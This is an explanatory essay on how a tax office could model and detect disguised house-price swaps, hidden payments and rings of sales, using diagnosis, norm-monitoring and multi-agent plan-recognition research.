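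A tax office that receives only declarations and receipts can't tell whether the buyer ever visited the house, though an estate agent or a surveyor might know. Even then, her lack of interest would suggest only that someone else had made the decision, as happens openly when people buy for an employer or an elderly parent.

In the last step the modeller turns each actor's part into a script. The 2014 paper uses AgentSpeak(L), a programming language for agents that have beliefs and goals, in which each rule consists of an event, any conditions and a series of actions. The buyer's payment takes three rules:

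1. When the buyer decides to accept an offer, he tells the seller and takes on an obligation to pay.
2. When he has an obligation to pay, he adopts the goal of paying.
3. When he has that goal and believes that he has enough money, he sends the payment and concludes that he has paid.

His conclusion may be wrong, for example if the bank loses the transfer. A dishonest script could differ from this one in the second rule. The buyer in the example turns his obligation into a goal because he wants to comply. A buyer who never intended to pay could have the first rule without the second, and his messages would be identical to the honest buyer's until the payment fell due.

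Sileno and colleagues call a model valid if it produces all the messages in the story. They accept that several models can pass this weak test, so choosing between them becomes "a matter of justification". For example, X's declaration of a €5 million sale could come from the script of a swap or from that of an owner who does not know what his house is worth.

The procedure has had little testing on wrongdoing. The 2014 paper models an honest sale. The software for *The Institutional Stance in Agent-based Simulations* includes a story of non-compliance, but it is the myth of Achilles avoiding the Trojan War. Sileno and colleagues also leave open how to merge several stories into one agent-role, which a tax office would need to do because every swap differs in some details.

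### Why the method needs models of wrongdoing

Sileno and colleagues recount that early programs for diagnosing faulty machines contained explicit descriptions of the faults. Later programs dropped these because manufacturers of electronic parts describe only how a part behaves when it works.

In consistency-based diagnosis, which Raymond Reiter set out in 1987, a program deduces what a machine should do using only the normal behaviour of each component, the connections between components and the initial state. If the machine does something else, the program looks for a minimal set of components whose failure would remove the contradiction.

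A description of this kind is a weak fault model. It defines correct behaviour and counts everything else as a fault, so it treats all faults alike. Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams observed in 1989 that a diagnostic program using such a model treats a light bulb as equally likely to burn out or to become permanently lit, even when disconnected. Suppose one of two bulbs on the same battery is dark and the other is lit. An electrician will blame the dark bulb, but the program can also return the diagnosis that the battery is flat and the lit bulb is shining without current, because its model doesn't rule this out.

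Abductive diagnosis uses strong fault models, which describe particular faults as well as normal behaviour. Doctors work in the same way when they study diseases and their symptoms as well as healthy bodies, and then look for a disease that explains a patient's symptoms. In their slides, Sileno and colleagues describe a failure in consistency-based diagnosis as an inconsistency with the specification, and a failure in abductive diagnosis as a consistency with an explicitly faulty model.

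Sileno and colleagues give two reasons for a tax office to approach diagnosis as doctors do rather than as engineers do. First, engineers know their machines well enough to treat every deviation as an error, but a taxpayer who deviates from the usual pattern may have a good justification. Second, the diagnosis has a different purpose. An engineer can replace a faulty part without knowing how it failed, but a tax office needs to know why a taxpayer deviated, because an arithmetic mistake calls for a different remedy from a deliberate scheme.

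The swap gives a more pressing reason. Role-based checking relies on weak fault models, because norms describe only correct conduct, so it finds nothing to diagnose in the swap. Adding a norm about prices would let it flag the low price but not explain it. With a model of the swap, the tax office can look for a second cheap sale in the opposite direction, between parties with ties to those in the first.

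Strong fault models cover only the schemes that someone has described or that a program has generated by search, whereas a weak model can reveal a failure that no one foresaw. A tax office can use both. De Kleer and Williams added descriptions of faults to consistency-based diagnosis, and other researchers later expressed both kinds of diagnosis in one logical framework.

Alexander Boer and Tom van Engers applied this line of work to public administration in two 2011 papers. One introduces agent-roles to represent the cases of compliance and non-compliance that legal experts describe. The other, *Diagnosis of multi-agent systems and its application to public administration*, treats the agent-role as the object of diagnosis, with the stated aim of identifying agent-role instances that do not conform to expectations.

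An instance of an agent-role is an occasion on which somebody plays it. Someone diagnosing a machine looks for a faulty part, such as a bulb. In a society, Boer and van Engers look for a pattern of conduct, which one person or several may carry out, rather than a faulty person. They also use diagnosis to explain what drives policy making and requests to change an administration's computer systems. An office that keeps finding the same scheme has a reason to redesign its forms or ask for a new law.

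### Whether a group can intend anything

A sceptic can object that families and firms have no minds. The father and the daughter each have intentions, but the tax office made up "the intention of X" to connect two sales.

Boer and Sileno can accept most of this, because they rely on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance and don't claim to have discovered a group mind. Taking this stance means treating something as a rational being that acts to further its goals in the light of its beliefs. When a child walks towards some sweets, an observer can predict her next move far more easily by assuming she wants them than by studying her physiology. Boer and Sileno concede that this stance is more prone to error than others, but they value it because it yields a lot of information for a reasonable amount of effort.

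They count a person, a country or a computer program as an agent if an observer can predict its behaviour fairly accurately by ascribing beliefs, desires and intentions to it. For their purpose, it does not matter whether these mental states really exist or are by-products of unconscious activity in the brain. The sceptic's objection to X therefore also applies to the father on his own, since the tax office has no access to his mind either.

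This is a good defence of the method, but it makes prediction the test. If the tax office ascribed a plan to X because it had found two cheap sales, those sales can't also confirm the plan. The ascription has to lead the office to evidence that was not yet in the file, such as a letter that fixes both prices at once.

What counts as one agent also depends on the observer. Boer and Sileno recall an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in which a farmer attributes a famine to drought while an international authority blames the government for failing to build up reserves. Similarly, a tax office may treat the father and daughter as one agent, while a court dividing an inheritance may treat them as two.

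The choice matters once the tax office moves from finding a scheme to penalising people for it. Boer and Sileno note that legal systems base responsibility on the assumption that mental states matter in reasoning about human behaviour. A model that treats Y as a single agent may predict both sales correctly without showing what each member of Y knew.

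## Choosing what to watch, and what no monitor can see

Even with a full description of a swap, a tax office may be unable to test every sale against it. Declarations arrive all year, and Sileno and colleagues expect that reconstructing the story behind each one would overwhelm the office. They therefore split the work into two stages, drawing on psychological theories that separate quick, shallow thinking from slow, careful thinking.

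In the monitoring stage, the office applies a quick test to every incoming record, such as a declaration. Only records that the test flags go on to the diagnosis stage, where the office works out which scenarios could have produced them and may collect more evidence.

Filtering can greatly reduce the number of comparisons. If the filter flags 50 of a year's 10,000 sales, an investigator has 1,225 pairs to compare instead of almost 50 million. The drawback is that nobody looks again at a sale the filter doesn't flag. If it flags neither half of a swap, the investigator will miss the swap, even with a good model of it.

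### Contrasting the scenarios

Sileno and colleagues choose what to watch by a contrast principle: a monitor should look for whatever differs between the records of compliant and non-compliant scenarios. The office runs each model, lists the records that would reach it, crosses out what the scenarios have in common and keeps the rest. With houses worth €10 million, the lists look like this:

| Scenario | Declarations | Tax receipts | Difference from an ordinary honest sale |
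|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sale | One at €10 million | One for €600,000 | None |
| Non-payment | One at €10 million | None | No receipt |
| Underpayment | One at €10 million | One for €300,000 | Tax is 3% of the declared price |
| Swap | Two at €5 million | Two for €300,000 | Low price, and a second sale |
| Honest exchange | Two at €10 million | Two for €600,000 | A second sale |

Norm checking already catches the missing receipt and the underpayment. The swap differs from an honest sale in its low price and its second sale, but only the low price distinguishes it from an honest exchange, in which two owners trade houses at full price. Watching for second sales could also miss a swap, because four people with different names can hide the connection between the sales. The ratio of tax to price is no use to the office, because it is 6% in both the swap and the exchange.

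The scenarios also differ in ways that the file does not record. X and Y may have exchanged letters that fix both prices, and X may have refused a better offer. Sileno and colleagues restrict the contrast to what the monitor can observe, and if nothing observable differs, the monitor cannot recognise the non-compliance. They also argue that when an administration makes its forms easier for citizens, it should put matching effort into its back office. A tax office that drops a question from its declaration form may lose the only answer that would have distinguished two scenarios.

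A tax office could skip the models and keep a list of warning signs. Sileno and colleagues accept this in principle but point out that it assumes evidence of the conduct keeps reaching the observer in the same way, which can change in a society. If the land registry started publishing prices a year late, an office with a model of the swap could revise only its account of how the records arrive, while an office with just a list would have to work out again which signs still meant anything. They leave a formal definition of the contrast operation to later work, so for now an analyst has to carry it out by hand.

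### The price filter

To use the low price as a warning sign, the office has to set a threshold. Sileno and colleagues write the test in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Their rule flags a sale if the declared price is at or below 60% of the market price. They say they chose this figure arbitrarily and statistical methods may give better ones. They also expect a real filter to combine several signs with different weights.

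For a house worth €10 million, the rule flags any declared price up to €6 million, so it flags both of the €5 million declarations by X and Y. If X and Y know the rule, they can avoid being flagged by declaring €6.1 million. The tax on each sale is then €366,000, which is €234,000 less than the full €600,000. The €5 million declaration saved them €300,000 per sale, so they keep 78% of that saving.

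The filter still limits the damage, much as a minimum price written into a norm would. X and Y must declare more than €6 million to escape it, so they save less than €240,000 on each sale, which is 40% of the tax due at full price.

Raising the threshold to 90% would reduce the limit to €60,000, but the office would have far more honest sales to examine. If 10,000 honest prices followed a bell curve around the office's estimates, with a standard deviation of 15% of the estimate, the 60% rule would flag about 38 of them, an 80% rule about 910 and a 90% rule about 2,500. These numbers depend on the assumed spread, but any office that tightens its filter has to carry out more diagnoses.

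One advantage of a filter over a norm that sets a minimum price is that the office can keep its threshold secret or change it from time to time, whereas the state has to publish a norm. X and Y would then have to guess how low a price would be safe. A tax adviser with many clients might still learn roughly where the threshold lies by noticing which clients' sales the office questions.

### Where the market price comes from

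The rule requires a market price, which is in neither the declaration nor the receipt. Experts at the tax administration told Sileno and colleagues that investigators look for fraud by comparing sales with average market prices. But these averages are hard to obtain and may not suit the house in question. Advertised prices often differ from what buyers pay, houses vary, the land register may not match the actual property, and neighbourhood values change.

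An error in the estimate shifts the threshold. If the office values the €10 million house at €8 million, it will flag only prices up to €4.8 million, and the €5 million declaration will pass. The office could hire a valuer, but doing this for every sale would defeat the purpose of a cheap filter.

Sileno and colleagues suggest using earlier sales of the same house instead. They say the new owners in a swap tend to resell soon afterwards at a much higher price, even when house prices are fairly stable. If Y buys property A for €5 million and sells it to a stranger for €10 million a few months later, the office can use the second price to judge the first. The stranger has no part in the scheme, so Y has every reason to ask for the full value.

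This check works only after the resale. X and Y each wanted the other's property, and if they keep what they bought, the office may wait decades for the second price. Sileno and colleagues give no figures for how many swappers resell quickly. If X bought property A recently, the office can compare the €5 million with what he paid instead of waiting, but many houses have no recent sale. The check can also flag a builder who buys a ruin cheaply, restores it and sells it at a profit.

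### When two scenarios leave the same record

Even a perfect estimate of the market price leaves some cases undecided. Sileno and colleagues describe a hidden payment, in which X wants to give Y €300,000 and Y would like X's house, worth €500,000. X sells it to Y for €200,000, so the €300,000 difference is the gift. This usually benefits both, because property transfers are generally taxed less than other transfers. In another of their scenarios, X doesn't know the local prices and sells the same house for €200,000 by mistake.

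In both cases, the office receives a declaration for €200,000 and a receipt for €12,000. The filter correctly flags both sales, but because the records are identical, no norm checker, agent-role model or language model can tell the sales apart from these records alone. If the office looks up whether X and Y are related, it may be able to tell them apart, but only because it has added another record.

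Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, make this limit part of their definition of a monitor. They call one complete history of a system a run. When run *r* takes place, the monitor produces a set *m*(*r*) of all the runs that it considers possible. It then gives one of three results:

- violation, if every run in *m*(*r*) violates the norm;
- compliance, if every run in *m*(*r*) complies with it;
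- indifference, if some runs in the set comply and others do not.

Suppose a norm forbids hiding gifts in house prices. Whichever of the two sales took place, *m*(*r*) contains both the gift and the mistake, so the monitor returns indifference. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound if every violation it reports is real, and complete if it reports every real violation. A monitor that returns indifference here reports no false violations, but it is incomplete because it misses the gift.

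They also show that two monitors can combine their observations to determine whether a run complies, even when neither can do so alone. In their example, four runs differ in two facts, and the norm requires exactly one of the facts to be true. Each monitor can see only one fact, so it always has two possible runs left, one compliant and one in violation. Only the run that took place is possible for both monitors. Similarly, if a tax office knows the declared price and a bank knows the amount paid, neither can detect a false declaration until someone compares the two figures.

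### More records or a weaker norm

Dastani and colleagues mention that a designer whose monitor cannot observe enough can either obtain more information or weaken the norm until the monitor can check it.

Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, study where to place monitors on a limited budget, given the cost of each monitor, the part of the system it can observe and the norms that need watching. A tax office faces this choice when it decides whether to pay for valuations, bank records or access to a family register. The contrast principle can rule out some purchases in advance, because a source that would look the same in the honest and dishonest scenarios cannot help the office tell them apart.

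Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, work out how to weaken a norm. In their example, the speed limit is 60 mph, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80 mph. A camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. It can report a violation at 80, but it can't distinguish a legal 60 from an illegal 70, so the result for both is "undefined".

The norms they study have a triggering condition and a deadline. They prove that a monitor with a fixed set of yes-or-no questions has a best substitute for any such norm. Every breach of the substitute is also a breach of the original norm, so the monitor never punishes anyone unfairly. No other substitute with this property catches a breach that the best one misses. For the camera, the best substitute is a ban on driving faster than 70. A driver doing 70 escapes, because any substitute that caught them would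 also fine the driver doing 60.

The same reasoning would apply to a norm against selling a house for less than it is worth. Imagine a valuer whose estimates never exceed the true value by more than a quarter. If he values a house at €10 million, it must be worth at least €8 million, so the office can safely penalise any price below that. If the price is €9 million, the office can't tell whether the parties broke the norm. The 60% filter, by contrast, starts an inquiry and imposes no penalty, so an office can tolerate false alarms from it that would be unacceptable in a norm.

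### Inferring what nobody saw

A monitor can sometimes infer an unrecorded act from the records before and after it. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, test this with simulated robots that move between offices along corridors, only some of which have cameras. A norm forbids a robot to enter an office that another robot occupies.

In Criado and Such's worked example, one robot starts in office E, which the monitor has on record, and a camera later records it leaving office A. The only possible move is from E to A, which was occupied, so the monitor has identified a violation that no camera recorded. Another robot could have moved only to A or E, both of which were occupied. The monitor can't determine where it went but can infer that it broke the norm. Criado and Such call this second case a discovered violation.

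In simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots, a traditional monitor, which used only the moves the cameras recorded, detected 31% of the violations when cameras covered 40% of the corridors. A monitor that also reconstructed missing moves identified 40% and discovered another 12%. At 20% coverage, the traditional monitor detected 11%, while the other identified 14% and discovered another 9%. The second monitor used a fast, approximate form of reconstruction because trying every combination of moves takes too long in most large cases.

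The gain is large for a monitor with no additional cameras, but the setting favoured the monitor. The robots chose their moves at random and didn't try to avoid the cameras, whereas X and Y chose their prices because of what the office could see. The monitor also had a complete list of the moves open to each robot. A tax office has no such list for a father who accepts €5 million for a house worth €10 million. He may have received something in return, made a gift or honestly misjudged the market. The office could conclude that he had broken a norm, without knowing which, only if every possible explanation involved breaking one, and an honest misjudgement doesn't.

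The method also shows when a gap in the record is evidence. Criado and Such let their monitor report a breach of an obligation only if its record accounts for what every agent did, because otherwise the required act may have happened out of sight. If the record is incomplete and doesn't include the required act, the verdict is "unknown". Similarly, a tax office can treat a missing receipt as non-payment because every payment of the tax should pass through its books, but it can't conclude that X and Y exchanged no letter just because it has no copy, since it wouldn't expect to receive one.

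### Investigations that change what they investigate

Alechina and colleagues also show that giving a monitor more questions never increases the number of histories it cannot classify. This result assumes that the possible histories stay the same during questioning, but people may change their plans when they notice that someone is investigating them.

An engineer can usually measure a voltage without significantly affecting the machine, so she can choose her tests by cost and usefulness. Sileno and colleagues point out that a social investigator must also consider that people who suspect they are being watched may act to mislead the observer or abandon an unlawful plan as a precaution. If the office writes to X after the first cheap sale, Y might raise the price of the second or delay it until the office loses interest.

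If X and Y abandon the plan and declare full prices, the treasury benefits, but an investigator will find it harder to confirm that there was a scheme because the second half of the pattern never appears. A pair who instead move their next swap to €6.1 million cause more trouble, because the office still loses €234,000 on each sale and its filter no longer flags either of them.

The order of the inquiries therefore matters. Sileno and colleagues describe a common method from machine diagnosis that selects the single measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty about the explanation. The method is called myopic because it considers only one step at a time. It might select an interview with X, even though that would warn Y. Other methods plan several steps together, which Sileno and colleagues consider the right approach in principle when an investigator wants to control side effects.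 For example, the office might consult the land register and bank records before contacting either party.

In their own example, they set aside both the choice of further investigations and how suspects might respond, so the tax office works from a fixed set of declarations and receipts. Using the method on real taxpayers would also require a model of what they do after the first letter arrives.

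## Deciding whether suspicious records form one scheme

A hidden payment and a mistaken sale, which Sileno and colleagues call a "wrong appraisal", can leave the same record of a €500,000 house sold for €200,000. In both cases the tax office collects €12,000 instead of €30,000.

If there was a hidden payment, the missing €300,000 ended up with someone X wanted to have it, but if the appraisal was wrong, it ended up with a stranger. To tell the two explanations apart, the office needs a record of who is related to whom.

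### From two cheap sales to a swap

The diagnosis consists of rules in Prolog. An investigator asks the program a question, such as whether two sales form a swap, and the program works backwards from the question to look for facts that would make the answer yes. The first rule considers only what people did. It accepts two sales as a possible swap if they meet three conditions:

1. The filter has flagged both sales.
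2. The sales concern different properties.
3. The sales have different sellers and different buyers.

Sileno and colleagues say this isn't enough, because the parties may have acted independently. If the flagged sales all concern different houses and nobody appears in more than one of them, the rule accepts every possible pair, even sales by two owners who each misjudged the market, or two unconnected gifts.

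The second rule adds the relatedness condition, which requires the seller in each sale to share a structure, such as a family or a company, with the buyer in the other sale. In the disguised swap, the father who sold property A and the daughter who bought property B belong to the same family. The employee who sold property B and the director who bought property A belong to the same firm. The program now reports a swap.

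The rule doesn't require a tie between the family and the firm, though Sileno and colleagues would treat one as additional evidence.

A third rule covers single sales. If the filter has flagged a sale and its seller and buyer share a structure, the program reports a hidden payment. If Y is X's nephew, the €200,000 sale fits this rule. If the office finds no tie and no second sale, a wrong appraisal becomes more likely. Neither result is proof, because an uncle can misjudge the market when he sells to his nephew, and a family register doesn't list close friends.

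### What the rules miss

The rules use a declaration's date only to look up the market price at the time, so two sales twenty years apart can count as a swap. The parties to a real swap have a reason to hurry, since whoever sells first is €5 million worse off until the other sale goes through. Limiting the search to sales a few months apart would remove many false matches, but it could miss swaps between partners who trust each other enough to wait.

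The rules also allow both ties to come from the same structure. Suppose a mother sells a house cheaply to her son, and in the same year her brother sells one cheaply to his niece. The program reports a swap because all four belong to one family. It also reports two hidden payments, which is a better explanation. If the office required two different structures, it would miss two brothers who swap houses when their family is the only structure on record.

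In the simplest swap, X himself sells property A and buys property B. The program still looks for a structure that X belongs to, so it misses the swap if X has no recorded family or company. The office can fix this by adding a line that defines everyone as related to themselves. The same line also handles the case of the two brothers, because each of them then counts as a structure of his own.

Bribery is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer sells the €500,000 house to a planning official for €200,000 in return for a permit. The discount is a hidden payment, but the rule for hidden payments fails because the two usually have no tie apart from their bargain. The filter flags the sale, but the diagnosis still classes it as a wrong appraisal. Similarly, the father in the disguised swap could pay a stranger to buy property B on the family's behalf, and the program would find no tie between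 them.

A negative answer is weak evidence because Prolog makes the closed-world assumption, treating whatever it cannot prove as false. If the office has a family register but no list of company shareholders, the program will classify two business partners as unrelated. Sileno and colleagues list this as a limitation of their rules. They suggest generating all known scenarios that could explain a flagged sale, then filling in the facts the office has and discarding the scenarios those facts rule out. For the €200,000 sale, an investigator might be left with three possible explanations (a hidden payment, a wrong appraisal or half of a swap) and would know to check next whether X and Y are related.

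The program also runs only when somebody queries it. Sileno and colleagues would prefer each suspicious declaration to trigger a diagnosis when it arrives. The two declarations in a swap will rarely arrive on the same day, so the first diagnosis will usually find no match. The second declaration can be linked to the first only if the office has kept the first available for matching.

### Rings of sales

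Three owners can save tax in the same way by selling in a circle. Suppose X sells a house to Y, Y sells one to Z, and Z sells one to X. Each house is worth €10 million but sells for €5 million. Each owner pays and receives €5 million, and the office loses €900,000 over the three sales. A search for reciprocal sales finds nothing, because no two owners sell to each other.

Sileno and colleagues extend the pattern to any number of sales. Number the sales from 1 to *n*, and call the seller and buyer in sale *i* *s*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. The sales form a ring if two conditions hold:

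- *s*ᵢ is related to *b*ᵢ₋₁ for every *i* from 2 to *n*.
- *s*₁ is related to *b*ₙ.

The printed definition starts the first condition at *i* = 1, which would require a tie between the first seller and a nonexistent buyer 0. Starting at 2 fixes this, since the second condition already covers the first seller. The printed program for three sales also needs fixing, because it has a stray bracket and uses different names for the properties when it looks up the sales than when it checks that the properties differ.

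The definition gives the ordinary swap when *n* = 2. When *n* = 1, the first condition has nothing to apply to, and the second requires the seller to be related to the buyer of the same house. This case is the hidden payment, which Sileno and colleagues describe as a minimal version of a swap.

Gains and losses follow the same pattern. If a house is worth *V*ᵢ and sells for *p*ᵢ, the discount is *d*ᵢ = *V*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ. The group that sells in sale *i* loses *d*ᵢ and gains *d*ᵢ₋₁ on the house it bought in the previous sale, so it breaks even only if the two discounts are equal. Unless somebody makes a gift or settles a difference outside the record, every discount in a ring is therefore the same number of euros. In a hidden payment within a family, one relative loses €300,000 and another gains it, so the family as a whole breaks even.

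Because the rules don't compare discounts, they miss some swaps. Suppose property A is worth €10 million and property B is worth €20 million. X sells A to Y for €5 million and buys B for €15 million, so both discounts are €5 million. X has paid the €10 million difference in value, as he would in an honest exchange, but the office has lost €300,000 on each sale. The filter flags the sale of A, at 50% of its value, but passes the sale of B, at 75%. The swap rule accepts only flagged sales, so it misses this swap.

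An office with a model of the swap can start from the sale of A instead. It can list the people related to the buyer and the seller and check all their sales and purchases, flagged or not, for another discount of about €5 million. It would need to value only a few more houses and would find the sale of B without lowering the threshold for the whole market.

### What a match adds to a low price

If the filter has flagged both halves of a swap, an official doesn't need to connect them to collect the transfer tax alone, provided that the law taxes market value and the office can prove what the houses are worth. The office can then demand another €300,000 on each sale without knowing about the other sale.

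The agent-role model helps an investigator distinguish between possible explanations for the same low price. Each explanation calls for different evidence and may involve other taxes or offences.

| Explanation | Who gains from the low price | What to look for next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong appraisal | A buyer with no tie to the seller | How the seller arrived at the price |
| Hidden payment | A buyer whom the seller wants to benefit | A reason for the gift, and any tax due on it |
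| Swap | Both sides, because each also buys cheaply | The other sale, and an agreement that covers both |
| Bribe | A buyer who can do the seller a favour | A decision by the buyer in the seller's interest |

Looking at more people at once can change which explanation seems best. Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2012), in *Efficient Context Free Parsing of Multi-agent Activities for Team and Plan Recognition*, give an example in which one person stands guard, another collects money, a third threatens somebody, and all three leave in one vehicle. The first two fit a cash pickup by an armoured car crew. Pickups are much more common than robberies, so an observer who is free to ignore the third person will consistently miss the robbery. If the observer has to account for all three, they will choose the robbery, because a cash pickup gives nobody a reason to make threats.

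The same reasoning applies to the disguised swap. Taken alone, the father's sale could easily be the result of a wrong appraisal, and so could the sale to his daughter. But if both were, the father lost €5 million by mistake, his daughter gained €5 million from someone else's mistake, and the other parties to the two sales work for the same firm by coincidence. A swap would explain both prices and the shared employer.

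### Rings that form by accident

However, coincidences become common when an office has many sales to compare. For illustration only, suppose the filter has flagged *m* sales, all innocent, and any given seller and buyer are related with probability *p*, independently of everyone else.

There are about *m*ⁿ ways to choose *n* of these sales in order. This counts each possible ring *n* times, once for each sale that could come first, so there are about *m*ⁿ/*n* possible rings. The probability that all *n* ties in a given ring exist is *p*ⁿ, so the expected number of accidental rings is about (*mp*)ⁿ/*n*.

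With *m* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.01, *mp* is 10. Even if nobody has done anything wrong, the office should expect 10 rings of one sale (cheap sales between relatives), about 50 rings of two, 333 of three and 2,500 of four. With these numbers, accidental rings of four are 50 times as common as accidental rings of two, so a ring of four is not stronger evidence just because it seems too elaborate to be an accident.

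If *mp* is below 1, longer rings become rarer instead. The office controls *m* through the threshold of its price filter. The bell curve of 10,000 honest prices in the earlier example gives these results when *p* = 0.01:

| Filter flags prices up to | Honest sales flagged | Accidental rings of two | Accidental rings of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of market price | 38 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 80% of market price | 910 | 41 | 251 |
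| 90% of market price | 2,500 | 313 | 5,208 |

Loosening the filter therefore increases accidental rings faster than it increases flagged honest sales. Moving the threshold from 80% to 90% multiplies the number of honest sales flagged by less than three, the number of accidental rings of two by more than seven, and the number of accidental rings of three by about twenty.

*Mining of Massive Datasets*, by Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman, gives a general warning that it calls Bonferroni's principle. Before searching for a pattern, an investigator should calculate how many times it would appear in random data. If that number is much larger than the number of real cases she hopes to find, almost everything she finds will be due to chance.

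In their example, the police look for plotters by searching hotel records for pairs of people who stayed at the same hotel on two different days. The data cover a billion people over 1,000 days. Each person visits a hotel one day in a hundred and picks one of 100,000 hotels at random. About 250,000 pairs match, even though nobody is plotting. If the data also included ten real pairs of plotters, the police would have to investigate about 250,000 innocent pairs to find them.

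A tax office with 1,000 flagged sales faces a less extreme problem. If there were 20 real swaps alongside the 50 accidental rings of two, just over a quarter of its matches would be genuine. The office could raise that share by counting only pairs of sales that are close in time and have similar discounts. If sales are spread evenly over a year, only about 8 of the 50 accidental pairs will have both sales within 30 days of each other. If one in five of those also has similar discounts by chance, fewer than two will remain. Most real swaps should pass both tests as long as the partners want to finish quickly and break even, although partners who know about the tests can delay a sale or settle part of the difference in cash.

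The estimate also depends on what counts as a tie. If a tenth of the adults in a town work for one employer, a random seller and buyer will both work there with probability 0.01, so counting a shared employer as a tie would by itself produce all the accidental rings in the example. Counting only households and companies that one of the parties controls would make *p* much smaller, but the office would miss swaps arranged through looser ties.

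Independence is the least realistic assumption. Three siblings who divide up their parents' houses may sell to one another at low prices in the same year, producing several rings without intending to avoid tax. An office therefore can't rely on the formula to predict how many false matches it will get in a real market. It would need data on real families and firms to do that.

### The cost of searching

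An office can find short rings quickly by starting with a flagged sale, looking up the seller's relatives and checking whether any of them bought a house in another flagged sale. In the example with 1,000 sales, each seller is related to about 10 buyers, so the office has about 10,000 links to follow. Each sale added to a ring multiplies the work by about 10, so a search for rings of six would involve around 100 million sequences of sales. With only 38 flagged sales, most searches would end at the first step.

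Choosing among the rings is harder, because many of them overlap. If the father's sale fits into three rings, at most one can explain why he sold cheaply. The office therefore has to judge the explanations as a set. Sileno and colleagues note that the work of diagnosis can grow exponentially with the number of components in a system.

Engineers usually limit this work by preferring the diagnosis with the fewest faulty components. If one broken valve explains every symptom, they consider that before any combination of five faults. Sileno and colleagues point out that a tax office can't apply this rule directly. An engineer has a list of the machine's parts, but a tax office has no list of the groups playing the agent-roles that make up a scheme.

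The preference also leads to contradictory conclusions depending on what the office counts. Suppose it has two cheap sales to explain. If it counts separate causes, one swap is a better explanation than two mistakes, but by the same reasoning one enormous conspiracy would be the best explanation of all 1,000 flagged sales. If it counts dishonest people, two mistakes are a better explanation than a swap because they involve none, and the office will never find a scheme.

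Work on plan diagnosis suggests a partial answer. *Diagnosis of single and multi-agent plans* (Witteveen, Roos and colleagues, 2005) considers plans that repeat the same kind of action, so that an error in one instance can predict the same error in a later one. It adds causal rules that connect such errors and replaces the usual minimal diagnosis with one that accounts for these connections. In a housing market, a valuer who undervalues a whole neighbourhood could cause twenty cheap sales. An office that treated them as twenty independent mistakes would greatly underestimate the probability of an innocent explanation.

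### Recognising plans and teams together

Multi-agent plan recognition is a closely related problem, in which an observer infers which agents are working together and what each team is doing. Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle, in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2010), describe the record as a grid with a column for each agent, a row for each time step and one act in each cell. The observer also has a library of team plans, which are smaller grids, each with a value. A plan fits the record if its acts match consecutive rows in some choice of columns. The observer looks for the set of fitting plans that covers every cell exactly once and has the highest total value.

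With one agent, the observer only has to cut a single column into segments. Banerjee and colleagues show that this can be done in polynomial time, provided that the library spells out every plan in full. With many agents, the problem is NP-complete, even if every plan in the library involves a team of just three. A proposed covering is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case.

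Banerjee and colleagues propose a branch and bound method. It builds up an explanation plan by plan and abandons it as soon as even the best possible completion would be worse than a full explanation it has already found. They tested it on 2,400 random problems with 20 agents and 100 time steps. It did significantly less work than a search that abandoned nothing, and the reduction tended to increase with the number of possible solutions.

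Later results show that some restrictions make the problem easier, such as fixing the number of agents. Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2015) prove in *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if this number is fixed, but is NP-complete if it can vary, even with a single time step. A tax office therefore has good reason to start from one flagged sale and the few people connected to it, instead of trying to explain the whole market at once.

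Knowing which agents can work together also helps. *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2011) gives polynomial-time methods for teams that never change, if no team has more than two members or if the ties between agents form a simple shape, such as a chain or a star. A 2012 paper by Banerjee and colleagues allows teams to form only along ties between agents. If teams can change over time, the problem is NP-complete even when the ties form a chain.

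The relatedness condition reduces the search in the same way, since the program considers only groups linked by a recorded tie. It therefore misses the developer and the planning official, who had no prior tie. An investigator who drops the condition to catch such people will again have to consider every pair of flagged sales, with the price as her only evidence.

The 2011 paper proves that plan recognition is NP-complete even for a single agent if it can switch back and forth between activities. The firm's director does this when he buys property A as part of a swap and then buys a flat for his son. Someone has to work out which of his purchases belong together, and the number of ways to divide them doubles with each new purchase.

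Other researchers avoid listing every possibility in advance. Banerjee and Kraemer (2011), in *Branch and Price for Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, generate candidate team activities only as the search needs them. In tests on a block-stacking problem and on computer intrusions, this worked better than an earlier method that listed all the candidates first, then pruned them. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, consider only coherent explanations, in which team members agree on what they are doing. They prove that the number of such explanations grows only in proportion to the size of the plan library. This approach suits an observer who already knows who is on the team, but a tax office usually still has to find that out.

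*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) tests a system that infers both the teams and their goals. The test uses four simulated agents that stack blocks in two teams of two. The agents can be assigned to the two labelled teams in six ways, and each team has 1,092 possible goals, so the observer has 6 × 1,092², or 7,154,784, explanations to compare at every step.

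The researchers first trained a neural network to stack blocks for any given team and goal. The system scores an explanation by how likely the network would have been to take the agents' actual actions. It scores each team separately and adds the scores, so it can reject a whole division into teams when even the best goals for those teams would score too low. By the last step it had to build only 10 complete explanations, but it reached the same top answer as a full search and ran 2.43 to 2.91 times as fast. It identified the correct teams after 1.6 steps on average and their goals after about 6 or 7.

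This is good evidence that an observer can sometimes recover hidden teams from conduct alone. But Thomas and colleagues used only five recorded runs at each of four noise levels, and each team worked in its own area with its own blocks. The system also saw every action, whereas a tax office sees only declarations and receipts. Teams' separate scores can be added up only if no team's score depends on another team's goal. X and Y don't meet this condition as separate teams, because X's low price makes sense only if Y also intends to sell cheaply. The office would have to treat everyone in the swap as one team, which could mean twenty people in a ring of ten sales.

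## How well linked identities can be found in practice

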